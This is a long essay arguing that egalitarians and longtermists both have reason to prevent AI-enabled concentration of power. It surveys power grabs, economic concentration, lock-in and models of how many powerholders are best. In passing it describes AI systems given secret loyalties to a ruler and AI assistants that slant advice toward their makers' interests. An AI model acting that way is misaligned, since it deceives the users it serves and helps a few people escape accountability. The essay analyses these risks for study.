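# Preventing AI-enabled concentration of power as a shared priority for egalitarians and longtermists

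## Two moral views and what AI-enabled concentration of power means

AI-enabled concentration of power would occur if artificial intelligence (AI) let one actor or a small group gain lasting control over decisions that affect most people. The actor could be a head of state, a company's leadership or a government as a whole. Researchers usually treat this risk separately from the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because here some humans stay in charge. But many scenarios would involve some of both.

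Egalitarians and longtermists have otherwise different priorities, but both have taken an interest in AI-enabled concentration of power or might be expected to. Egalitarians hold that inequality between people, in goods or in standing, is bad or unjust, and some of them give human extinction little extra weight. Longtermists hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. If both have good reason to want AI-enabled concentration of power prevented, someone who cannot decide between the two views could still support work to prevent it.

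### Power and its concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist, a definition they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. A company can have this kind of power without public office or weapons if a government cannot do without its software.

Their definition of extreme concentration has three requirements: AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

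The acquisition of power can begin with unequal access to the best AI models. One laboratory's lead may compound over years, widen suddenly if AI systems start improving AI systems, or pass to someone else overnight through hacking or government seizure. Hardware is another source of advantage. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia made 83 percent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Even with equal access to models, a government with a large security apparatus could do more with a given model than its citizens could.

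Disempowerment may be political (coups, mass surveillance, the capture of regulators), economic (the loss of labour income), military, or informational (control over what people know). The extreme case differs from existing inequality of power in being entrenched. Rulers have always needed generals and officials who might desert them, workers have been able to withhold their labour, and dictators have eventually died. AI could weaken each of these checks. Loyal AI systems could replace officials, automation could make strikes ineffective, and AI systems could keep acting on a ruler's values after the ruler's death.

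Power is very unevenly distributed today. *Extreme power concentration*, researcher Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that as of about September 2025, over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as one percent. Hadshar is concerned that this remaining dispersion of power could be lost.

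### How AI could concentrate power

Hadshar describes three routes: power grabs, economic forces and interference with public understanding.

In a power grab, a small group uses AI to take over an existing institution. Suppose an army comes to depend on autonomous weapons, and its engineers have trained them to obey the president instead of the law. The president can then turn them on parliament, and no officer is left to refuse the order. This would be an AI-enabled coup, a seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. The developer might also have given the weapons a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Even without such technology, sixty soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey in 1967, because other forces did not intervene. Hadshar adds that capturing one government is only a step, since no government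 today makes all the important decisions.

Economic forces could concentrate power without anyone seizing it. About half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. A company or country with a monopoly on AI that can do most of that work could collect much of this money, reinvest it and grow faster than everybody else until it owned nearly everything. Hadshar calls this "outgrowing the world", and the obstacles she lists are considerable. The leader would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading and stay united. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, likewise treats radical concentration of the world economy as a tail risk, an improbable outcome with very large consequences.

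Interference with public understanding is the least studied route. Suppose two AI companies want to merge and citizens ask their AI assistants whether the merger is a good idea. If those companies built the assistants, the advice may favour the merger, either by design or because nobody checked what the training rewarded. Hadshar doubts that such interference would be enough by itself, but it could keep people from noticing or resisting the other two routes. The routes also reinforce one another, since wealth buys political influence, and control of a government makes it easier to amass wealth and manage what the public hears. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, Hadshar says that extreme concentration could arrive without a coup, while elections still take place but no longer matter much.

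### Varieties of egalitarianism

The most familiar egalitarians care about equality of shares. Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* distinguishes egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself from those who think it is unjust, and so object to how people caused it or failed to correct it. To test the difference, Parfit compares two versions of a world whose two halves do not know of each other. In one, half the people have a well-being level of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everyone has 145. The unequal version is better on average, and its inequality causes no envy or domination because the halves have no contact. Anyone who still prefers the equal version on grounds of equality must think inequality is bad in itself.

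That belief faces what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. If a disaster lowered the better-off to everyone else's level and helped nobody, anyone who believes inequality is bad in itself would have to call the result better in one respect.

Prioritarians avoid the objection by giving a benefit more moral weight the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how other people fare. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. How much extra weight the badly off should get is a matter of judgement, and it can change the verdict. In the two-halves example, if moral value rises with the square root of a person's level, the unequal world scores slightly higher (an average of 12.07 against 12.04). If it rises with the natural logarithm, which favours the worse off more strongly, the equal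 world scores higher (4.98 against 4.95).

Relational egalitarians focus on how people relate to one another. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) argues that philosophers had become preoccupied with compensating people for bad luck and had lost sight of egalitarian movements' goal of ending oppression. On her account, equals "do not live at the mercy of others' wills", and unequal shares are objectionable when they create that kind of dependence. Citizens need equal votes, but for many other goods they need only enough to take part in society as equals.

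Anderson counts domination as a violation of freedom even when people consented to it by contract, so a population that traded away its political voice for a generous income would still have a complaint. She also holds that living at someone's mercy is an injury, whatever that person goes on to do. A relational egalitarian therefore has grounds to object earlier than Stead and Hobbs's definition would suggest, since it requires that an actor has used power to disempower others.

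Egalitarians also disagree about whom to compare. Those who think inequality is bad in itself have little reason to compare only people in one country, or only people alive now. Parfit remarks that they may regret that Inca peasants were worse off than people today. Prioritarians have the same universal scope. Egalitarians who speak of justice often confine it to members of one community, or to those who contribute to a shared product, and some versions exclude future generations. Anderson, for example, writes about what citizens of a democratic state owe one another. The restriction matters a great deal because the largest inequalities are global. Someone who applies equality only within the United States might be satisfied if Americans shared the proceeds of AI among themselves while other countries fell behind.

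### Why some egalitarians discount extinction

Discounting extinction means giving it little extra weight, either for moral reasons or because one judges its probability low or unknowable. Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with a war that kills everyone, and held that the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future lives. People with a person-affecting view reject that step because they hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist suffer no loss. With eight billion people alive, the war that kills everyone adds about 80 million deaths, which is terrible but small relative to the 7.92 billion deaths in the other war.

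One problem with the position should trouble egalitarians in particular. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) compares two futures. In the first, people now alive have great lives and a far larger number of later people have merely acceptable ones. In the second, people now alive have the acceptable lives and the later people have the great ones. Any policy large enough to bring about the second future instead of the first would also change who meets whom and which children they conceive, so the later people in the two futures are different individuals. Nobody is therefore worse off in the first future than they would have been in the second. Yet if the later population is large enough, the second future has more total well-being, a higher average and less inequality. A person-affecting egalitarian who denies that the second future is better must say that these advantages together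 are not enough to make it so. Wilkinson suspects that this is harder to accept than longtermism. He advises sceptics to argue instead about the facts of how likely anyone is to improve the far future, and by how much.

One argument of that kind is that the probabilities are doubtful. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, the astronomer Martin Rees gives civilisational collapse a 50 percent chance, and the median estimate for extinction among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference was 19 percent. These are judgements about three different events, and a person deciding between malaria nets and extinction research could reasonably hesitate to rely on any of them.

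*High risk, low reward*, a paper written for the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, grants the high estimates and turns them against the longtermist. In its simplest model every century has the same value *v*, and humanity faces the same extinction risk *r* in each. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries, because extinction will probably come soon. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the future is worth 999 centuries. Suppose each century has value *v* and extinction risk *r*, and an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The action raises the chance of survival by *fr*, and surviving is worth *v*/*r* (this century plus everything expected after it), so the action is worth *fv*. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk was 20 percent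 or 2 percent. A very small reduction may therefore be worth less than lifting several people out of poverty.

The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a dangerous period, after which risk will fall and stay low. If so, surviving would still have enormous value, but *High risk, low reward* finds the evidence for such a fall weak.

A third reason is that people who need help now have a claim to it. Prioritarians give great weight to a benefit for someone living on $3 a day, and less weight to benefits for later generations if those generations turn out to be much richer.

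Extinction still matters despite these reasons, because it would kill everyone alive, including the poorest. Cutting the chance of near-term extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million existing people in expectation. A person-affecting egalitarian who trusts that number should consider it a large benefit. They disagree with longtermists about how much to add for the generations that would never exist.

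### Varieties of longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill start from the number of people who may still live. If civilisation has a one percent chance of lasting the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable, with ten billion people per century, the expected number is 10<sup>15</sup>, about 100,000 times the present population. They also assume that a consequence matters equally whenever it occurs. From this they argue for a view stronger than longtermism in general: in many decisions, the best option overall is among the few with the best expected effects on the very long run. By the very long run, they mean everything after the next hundred or even thousand years. They acknowledge that the size of the future does not show that anyone can influence it.

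That gap divides longtermists. Those who put extinction first worry that later events will undo other efforts, such as today's reforms and institutions. Preventing extinction seems to be the exception, because extinction is irreversible. On this view, it is enough to keep civilisation going and to believe that its future will be good on balance.

Others care at least as much about how good the future will be if humanity survives. *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill's essay for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the case with numbers close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but would then achieve only a tenth of the value it could. Removing all risk to survival would add 20 percent of a tenth, or 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 percent,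 36 times as much. MacAskill still puts the two in the same range of priority, because improving the quality of the future may be much harder than preventing catastrophe. He counts reducing the concentration of power among humans as a way to improve the quality of the future.

MacAskill also questions whether extinction is such a special case. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that if AI systems took over, they would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the long run is already judging which civilisation would be better, so it is hard to insist that nobody can make such judgements about different human-run futures.

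### Lock-in and moral uncertainty

The reply to the worry about washing out depends on lock-in, which occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes extremely hard to reverse. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it as a change after which some feature of the long-run future that could have turned out in many ways has only a few outcomes with any real probability. Lock-in can occur even if escape is possible, and a central case is rulers who could change course but never will.

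MacAskill describes how a dominant world power might bring this about. It could train an AI system with at least human-level ability to enforce a constitution, and give it control of military and police machines. The power would store copies of the system in several places in case some were destroyed, and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted from their purpose. Such a regime would not depend on any ruler's lifespan or on the loyalty of successors. Nobody has built such a system, and the scheme assumes that engineers can give an AI exactly the goals they intend.

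Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct, rather than about facts. A person could be certain of every forecast about AI and still not know whether to give people not yet born the same weight as people who are poor today. For that person, a robust choice is one that does well, compared with the alternatives, on every moral view they take seriously.

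## The argument that both views should want it prevented

The argument for treating AI-enabled concentration of power as a shared priority has five steps.

1. AI-enabled concentration of power would do serious harm to things that egalitarians value.
2. It would make a bad lock-in more likely, and longtermists have strong reason to avoid one.
3. Some work that people can do now makes this concentration less likely.
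4. That work is therefore good on both views.
5. For someone unsure which view is correct, that work is therefore a robust choice.

The first three steps are disputable premises. Step 4 follows from them as long as the work has no side effects that outweigh its benefits on either view. Step 5 does not follow, because calling the work good means only that it is better than doing nothing, while a robust choice has to do well compared with the other things a person could do.

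Suppose a donor scores every use of a budget from 0 to 100 on each view, where 100 is the best use according to that view. Egalitarians score cash transfers for very poor people at 100, longtermists score pandemic prevention at 100, and both score work against concentration of power at 20. That work is good on both views, but each side rates another option five times as high, and splitting the budget between those two options would score about 50 on each view. If both sides instead scored the work at 80, it would be an excellent choice. All three premises are true in both cases, so they are not enough to determine how the donor should spend the money.

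The two sides may also have different dangers in mind. An egalitarian may worry mostly about a company that collects much of the world's income, and a longtermist about a government that nobody can remove. A tax on AI profits would address the company but do little about the government. Step 4 holds only if the same work reduces the danger each side has in mind.

### What egalitarians have to assume

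Relational egalitarians need to assume very little to want AI-enabled concentration of power prevented. They object to living at someone's mercy however that person treats them, so they would object even to a kind ruler with lasting control over decisions that affect most people.

Whether prioritarians should oppose the concentration of power depends on how they expect the powerful to behave. Whoever owned a fully automated economy could give every poor person an income far above today's poverty line at little cost. A prioritarian who expected that to happen might accept the concentration of power, since the worst off would gain. Prioritarians can agree that it would do serious harm only if they expect the powerful to be ungenerous, or too unreliable to trust with the livelihoods of billions.

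*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives one reason for pessimism, which is that the people most likely to become global dictators are also more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. The evidence comes from writing about past dictators, who are few, and it may not apply to the owners of a company. A more general reason is that full automation would leave poor people with little to bargain with, because governments and employers would lose some of their present interest in a healthy and educated workforce.

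Egalitarians who think unequal shares are bad in themselves would object to extreme concentration of wealth even if the poor gained from it. They would have less reason to object to a ruler who seized all political power and then gave everyone equal incomes.

### What longtermists have to assume

Longtermists who doubt that anyone can steer the far future often point out that hardly any political arrangement has lasted. MacAskill replies that this instability had causes that may disappear. Rivalry between countries, companies and ideologies has forced societies to change, and a single dominant power would have no rivals. Successive generations have also rejected their parents' values, but a regime that could choose the preferences of its own AI systems, and eventually of its citizens' children, might not need a secret police, because nobody would want to rebel.

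Such a regime would not have to secure itself forever at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can be fairly sure of keeping power for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The mathematics is that of survival. If *H*(*t*) is the total risk of losing power that a regime accumulates up to time *t*, its chance of lasting that long is

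*S*(*t*) = e<sup>−*H*(*t*)</sup>

A regime whose risk of collapse stays constant eventually falls, because *H* grows without bound. If the risk shrinks fast enough, *H* approaches a finite limit and the regime has a real chance of never falling. For example, a regime with a constant 10 percent chance of collapse in each decade has about a one in 200 chance of lasting 500 years. If the chance instead starts at 10 percent and halves every decade, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

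Longtermists also need to believe that the result would be bad, since a good arrangement could last just as long. MacAskill points to the character of likely dictators and the loss of open debate. Moral progress has often depended on people having to defend their views against critics, whom a dictator can avoid. A bad outcome isn't certain, because a dictator could still choose to reflect at length or give up power. But a dictatorship would also lose a benefit of having many centres of power, which is that people with different moral outlooks can trade, each giving way on what matters less to them. This argument doesn't settle how many centres of power would be best.

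MacAskill expects uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, and those other events include the settlement of space as well as concentration of power.

Some longtermist reasoning favors allowing power to be concentrated. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) discusses a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which people can build weapons of mass destruction in a garage. Preventing disaster might then require surveillance of the entire world, and whoever ran it would have enormous power. Longtermists also commonly argue that very high stakes can outweigh ordinary political constraints, such as the need for consent. A longtermist who prioritizes extinction far above every other risk could therefore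 accept a concentration of power in exchange for safety.

Schmidt and Barrett answer that a permanent state of emergency should alarm longtermists because it makes bad values more likely to be locked in. They argue that free societies are less likely to lock in contested values and have more room to experiment and learn from mistakes. They know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. Some of that correlation may come from wealth, since rich countries are more often democratic. The longtermist premise that the danger of lock-in outweighs whatever protection a concentrated power might offer is plausible but remains a matter of judgement.

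### Whether useful work exists

MacAskill concedes that improving the quality of the future may be hard, but he proposes ways to prevent autocracy. His proposals aim to keep democracies from becoming autocratic, make it harder for existing autocracies to entrench themselves with AI, and keep autocracies from dominating the world after AI overtakes human abilities. They include export controls on AI chips and communication tools that governments would find hard to censor.

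Some of these measures could conflict. Speeding up AI development in democracies might keep an autocracy from taking the lead, but it could also feed an arms race or leave one democracy with overwhelming power. MacAskill adds that a democracy could turn autocratic once it no longer needed human labour. He expects many of the ideas to turn out misguided or even harmful on closer study. Some work could still help, as the argument assumes, but donors have little guidance here about which work to fund.

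### Earlier proposals for common ground

Researchers were looking for common ground in AI policy before most of them focused on concentration of power. They wanted to reconcile people concerned about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and intrusive surveillance, with people concerned about more advanced systems.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, gave each side a practical reason to pay attention to the other. Policies and collaborations that begin with today's problems can shape what happens later, so people concerned about the distant future should care about them. People working on present harms can use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. This argument supports learning from each other but doesn't require either side to change its priorities.

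Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought that the division caused confusion because the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflated four separate choices: whether to study current or much more advanced AI, immediate or distant effects, well-understood or speculative problems, and effects of every size or only extreme ones. A researcher might, for example, study whether today's algorithms could make inequality irreversible, which combines current technology with very distant effects.

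Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate the confusion with a dispute over superintelligence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk already.

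Some disagreements would remain even with clearer labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that someone who gives priority to the worst off will probably work on global fairness or social justice whatever they think about speculative risks. So egalitarians and longtermists could agree on every forecast and still choose different work.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a way to cooperate without settling such disagreements. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people endorse the same rule for different reasons. Such an agreement makes sense when the disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters could accept a list of rights without first agreeing on where rights come from.

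Stix and Maas assume that a united community has more influence on policy than a divided one, and support this with three historical cases. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel in 2003 between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley gave the field a reputation for irreconcilable division. In 1975, biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed missile defences during the Cold War kept to a few concrete goals and contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Three chosen cases cannot establish a general rule, and many other things influenced each outcome, but the cases do show that people can cooperate effectively on a narrow goal.

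A coalition of this kind requires less than a robust choice does. Each member only has to prefer the joint project to no project, and may spend most of their money elsewhere. A person who is uncertain between the two moral views has a single budget and must compare the joint project with everything else that budget could fund. A successful coalition against concentration of power would therefore be evidence for step 4, and much weaker evidence for step 5.

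A bolder claim is that concentrated power is the common cause of present and future harms. A handful of companies decide which AI systems to build, and everyone else bears the consequences, whether those are unfair hiring decisions or human extinction. If this claim is right, people who disagree about which harm is worse still have the same opponent and can work together to restrain the companies.

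The claim is partly right, because weak accountability makes it easier for a company to ignore either kind of harm. But many small developers could also release biased or dangerous systems, and competition among them might leave each with less time for safety. Giving governments control over the companies might only concentrate power in governments instead.

The agreement also has less support than the claim implies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) compares research on AI ethics with research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It associates ethics research with prioritarian or egalitarian values, and alignment research with mainly utilitarian values that extend to future generations. Both groups worry about limited accountability and about early design flaws that become hard to reverse. But the paper includes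 whether concentrated power in AI companies is antidemocratic among the fundamental issues on which people in the field disagree. It also warns that the two camps are stereotypes that overlap and have internal disagreements.

### A precedent from income inequality

The closest academic precedent concerns income. In *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, Schmidt and Juijn (2023) ask whether reducing inequality within rich countries would raise total human well-being over the next 50 years, the next 500 to 1,000 years, and all time. They consider only the effects of inequality, not whether it is bad in itself. They conclude that reducing it would raise well-being at every horizon, though they are less confident about longer ones.

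#### The next 50 years

The short-term case rests on an extra dollar being worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In surveys of life satisfaction, a doubling of household income is associated with a rise of about 0.3 points, at nearly any starting income. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year therefore adds about as much satisfaction as going from $80,000 to $160,000, at an eighth of the cost.

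The same relation implies that if a household on $160,000 gives $10,000 to a household on $10,000, the poorer one gains 0.3 points and the richer one loses about 0.03. This assumes that income causes the difference in satisfaction, and that the transfer costs nothing to administer and doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Schmidt and Juijn also cite studies in which people in more unequal rich countries report lower satisfaction, even after researchers account for household income. One study attributes the effect among poorer people to perceived unfairness and a lack of trust.

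#### The next 500 to 1,000 years

Over centuries, economic growth could matter more than any single transfer. The economist Tyler Cowen gives growth priority because small differences compound. If the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended up no richer than Mexico. If equality slowed growth, the long-term harm could exceed the short-term benefits.

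The evidence on how inequality affects growth is mixed. Inequality could slow growth by leaving poor children with little education, or speed it up by rewarding effort and investment. Schmidt and Juijn rely on a review by Federico Cingano, who found that studies published between 1994 and 2014 were about evenly split between the two effects. They give more weight to Cingano's own study of the OECD's mostly rich economies. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has all of it). A one-point fall was associated with annual growth about 0.15 percentage points higher.

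In Cingano's data, growth suffered when the poorest 40 percent of households fell further behind everyone else, but not when the very rich became richer. This finding supports raising low incomes, but gives little reason to expect that a few enormous AI fortunes would slow the economy.

Schmidt and Juijn find two more reasons to favour equality over this period. Inequality tends to persist, because wealthy people gain political influence and use it to protect their wealth. In recent data, rich countries with more inequality tend to have higher carbon emissions, although researchers find the opposite in poorer countries.

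#### All time

Schmidt and Juijn consider how inequality might affect the very long run, by changing the risk of extinction or the course that civilisation takes, though they admit that this part is speculative. Several of the mechanisms involve government. Inequality can let wealthy groups capture public institutions, and it can weaken the trust that makes people willing to pay for shared protection. One study they cite found that more equal countries had fewer deaths from natural disasters, after accounting for national income. An engineered pandemic is quite different from an earthquake, but surviving either depends on a working government.

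Another possible mechanism is political conflict. Inequality may divide voters, division may make war more likely, and war may lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. The most striking figure in support is a correlation of up to 0.95, depending on the years chosen, between US income inequality and polarisation in the House of Representatives. This is weak evidence that inequality causes polarisation, because two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. Polarisation could also increase inequality by blocking redistribution, or some third change could drive both. Schmidt and Juijn acknowledge that reverse causation and outside causes likely explain at least part of the correlation.

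The remaining steps from polarisation to extinction are also uncertain. If each of the three links independently had a one in two chance of being real, the whole chain would have a one in eight chance of holding. Schmidt and Juijn reply that nobody can run experiments on human extinction, so even weak evidence should change a careful person's expectations a little. This is a reasonable argument about whether equality helps or harms, but it does much less to show how large the benefit is.

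Schmidt and Juijn also consider whether a rich elite might protect the future better than voters would. Wealthy donors already pay for much of the research on extinction risk, and rich people may be more patient. They reply that lower income inequality would still leave large fortunes for philanthropy, and that waiting a few decades for a good return on an investment has little to do with caring about distant generations. A society that gambled on an enlightened elite and lost the power to check it might also be unable to reverse that choice, a point that applies to AI at least as well as it does to income.

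#### Other moral theories

The calculations assume that total well-being is what matters, so Schmidt and Juijn also consider other moral theories. Prioritarians still accept the conclusion, because they also care how much well-being there is. Egalitarians who object to inequality within a country have an additional reason to accept it. The case is more complicated for those who object to global inequality, because some policies that reduce it, such as admitting low-skilled migrants, can increase inequality at home. Relational egalitarians have a further reason to accept the conclusion, because large income gaps can lead to domination. Some libertarians would object to redistribution as a violation of property rights, though even Robert Nozick left open whether rights could be overridden to avert a moral catastrophe.

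The argument is hardest to make on a person-affecting view, which removes much of the value of preventing extinction. Schmidt and Juijn reply that improving the lives of people who will exist anyway can still matter on such views. They add that anyone who rejects the total view, which ranks outcomes by total well-being, should give it some small probability. Even that small probability, multiplied by the number of possible future people, makes the long-run effects dominate.

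This second reply is a problem for anyone looking for common ground. If a small probability that the total view is correct is enough to determine our priorities, we should follow longtermism whatever egalitarians think, and their agreement adds almost nothing. An egalitarian who discounts extinction has good reason to resist this way of handling moral uncertainty.

#### What carries over to AI

Schmidt and Juijn consider only inequality within rich countries, although the poorest people live elsewhere. They study income after taxes and transfers, and mostly leave out wealth and political power. They argue that reducing inequality is good on both views, but they do not choose a policy or ask whether this is the most effective use of money.

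The argument about AI depends on fewer causal steps than the one about income inequality. Inequality affects the far future through carbon emissions, weaker institutions or war, whereas an AI-enabled dictatorship would itself be the lock-in that longtermists fear. However, there is less evidence for the argument about AI, because economists have decades of income data from dozens of countries, but no country has yet had a government that could do without human supporters.

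### Suspicion about convenient agreement

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and biosecurity researcher, raised a general objection to arguments of this form in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016). Lewis imagines someone who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to support the arts. On learning that the listener cares more about human welfare, this person claims that donating to the opera is also the best way to improve welfare. The listener should be suspicious, because the best option by one standard will rarely also be the best by a very different standard. The speaker probably started from a favourite cause and then looked for reasons to support it.

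Schmidt and Juijn use similar reasoning when they doubt that the interests of patient investors would happen to match those of far-future people, and it applies to their own work too. Every long-term mechanism they examine favours equality except economic growth, where the result is uncertain. That pattern could be accurate, or it could arise because researchers have spent much more effort looking for the harms of inequality than for its benefits. People who want a broad coalition on AI also have a motive to exaggerate how much its members agree.

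The best reply starts from the fact that two moral views are more likely to share a high priority than a top priority. Suppose two views each rank the same 100 projects, and their rankings are unrelated. The chance that both put the same project first is one in 100, but the chance that at least one project appears in the top ten of both lists is about two in three. Someone who searches for a shared high priority will therefore probably find one, even without bias.

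But if someone picks a project in advance, the chance that it appears in both top tens is again only one in 100. Someone who already worked on concentration of power, and then found that egalitarians should support it too, therefore has a less likely coincidence to explain than someone who compared the two lists first.

The rankings would have to be connected to explain this. A tenant and an insurance company both want a fire alarm, one to stay alive and the other to avoid paying for a new building, and nobody finds this suspicious because the same fire threatens both. Relational egalitarians and longtermists are likewise worried about the same event, in which a few people gain control that nobody else can take back. Their agreement is therefore less surprising than the opera lover's, or than an agreement about income inequality, which affects the two concerns in separate ways.

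A shared cause explains why egalitarians and longtermists both support some action, but not why either should rank it highly. A tenant and an insurer both want to prevent fires, but the tenant might care more about a safe staircase. They may also disagree about which sprinkler system to choose, because the tenant wants to protect the bedrooms and the insurer wants to protect the most expensive rooms.

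### Three questions for any proposal

Anyone who applies the argument to a particular proposal has to ask:

1. Do both views favour the action, once they count its side effects?
2. How strongly does each view favour it, compared with other uses of the same money, time or political effort?
3. Do both views want the same version of it?

One of MacAskill's proposals shows how the answers can differ. He suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people vote to renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on a permanent arrangement started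 after five years, and the arrangement took effect four years later.

Egalitarians and longtermists both have some reason to favour expiry dates for the rules that govern advanced AI. Longtermists would gain a chance to correct mistakes before they became permanent, and egalitarians another chance to bargain for people who had no say in the original rules. Both would also have to consider the drawback MacAskill mentions, that powerful groups may spend heavily to influence each renewal.

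The longtermist's support is probably stronger, since the purpose of the proposal is to avoid permanent mistakes. An egalitarian might prefer to put the same political effort into a more generous welfare system. The two could also disagree about which rules should expire. If a law gave a few companies control of AI and guaranteed everyone an income from the profits, an egalitarian would want the control to end and the income to continue. A longtermist who was unsure which values should last might want both to come up for renewal.

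## How many people should hold power

People who oppose AI-enabled concentration of power can disagree about how widely power should be shared. Rule by a million people would be far less concentrated than rule by one, but it would leave out almost everyone. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the long-run future would go best with roughly 10,000 to a million powerholders, meaning people whose values determine what happens to the resources of the future, most of which are in outer space. Relational egalitarians would give a much larger number, because they think everyone has a claim to equal standing.

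The estimate starts from the premise that only a narrow range of likely futures achieves most of the value available, which Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* calls "no easy eutopia". A very good future could still be likely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for them. Much may therefore depend on whether anyone with power is aiming for the right future.

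### One devoted person among many

The first model, which Forethought credits to MacAskill, has three types of powerholder. Devoted people ("bodhisattvas" in the essay) want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse and flourishing societies, which the essay treats as the correct goal. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or space that humans never touch. Easygoing people might want a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way but care little about what happens in other galaxies.

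Suppose an auction then distributes the galaxies. Easygoing people bid up the prices of nearby galaxies, while distant ones stay cheap. Devoted people and rivals buy the distant ones. If they all have the same budget, the devoted people's share is *B*/(*B* + *R*), where *B* is the number of devoted people and *R* is the number of rivals. The model uses that share as the value of the future. With one devoted person and two rivals, the value would be one third, and without any devoted person it would be zero.

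The essay plots how value rises with the number of powerholders, *N*, without printing a general formula, but its assumptions imply one. Let *p* be the proportion of devoted people in the population and *q* the proportion of rivals. If powerholders are independent draws from that population, the chance that none of them is of either type is (1 − *p* − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and the value is then zero. Otherwise the devoted people can expect a share of *p*/(*p* + *q*). The expected value is therefore

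*V*(*N*) = *p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>]

If one person in 10,000 is devoted and one in 10,000 is a rival, the expected value is about 0.001 with ten powerholders, 0.43 with 10,000, and 0.50 with a million. Adding more people doesn't raise it further, because both types are almost certain to be present already, in roughly equal numbers.

Forethought guesses that between 0.1 and 50 percent of people are committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good, that 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 percent of those would start from the right moral intuitions. Multiplying these guesses gives a rate of devoted people between one in a million and one in four. If rivals are equally common, ten powerholders would be plenty at the highest rate, but even 10,000 would give an expected value of only 0.01 at the lowest. Forethought's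 range for the best number of powerholders reflects this uncertainty. Its models imply that each tenfold increase in powerholders adds about the same value, until the benefit levels off between 100,000 and a million.

The share of people who are rivals can matter more than the number who hold power. If one person in ten were a rival and one in 10,000 were devoted, the expected value could never exceed about 0.001, however many people held power. Forethought thinks most people today care little about distant galaxies, but accepts that they might want more of them after reflecting on their values or satisfying their other desires.

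Expected values also don't show a large risk. With 10,000 powerholders and the original rates, the chance that none of them is devoted is 37 percent. With 100,000, it falls to about one in 22,000, although the expected value rises only from 0.43 to 0.50. The model assumes that doubling the resources put to the best use doubles their value. Someone who thinks the first resources put to that use matter most should care more about avoiding an outcome worth nothing, and would want more than 10,000 powerholders.

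### The risk of a destroyer

A larger group is also more likely to include someone dangerous. Forethought therefore adds a fourth type, the destroyer, who could single-handedly ruin the future. A destroyer might start a wasteful race to claim space, or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. Someone could also threaten to do this to extort concessions and then carry out the threat.

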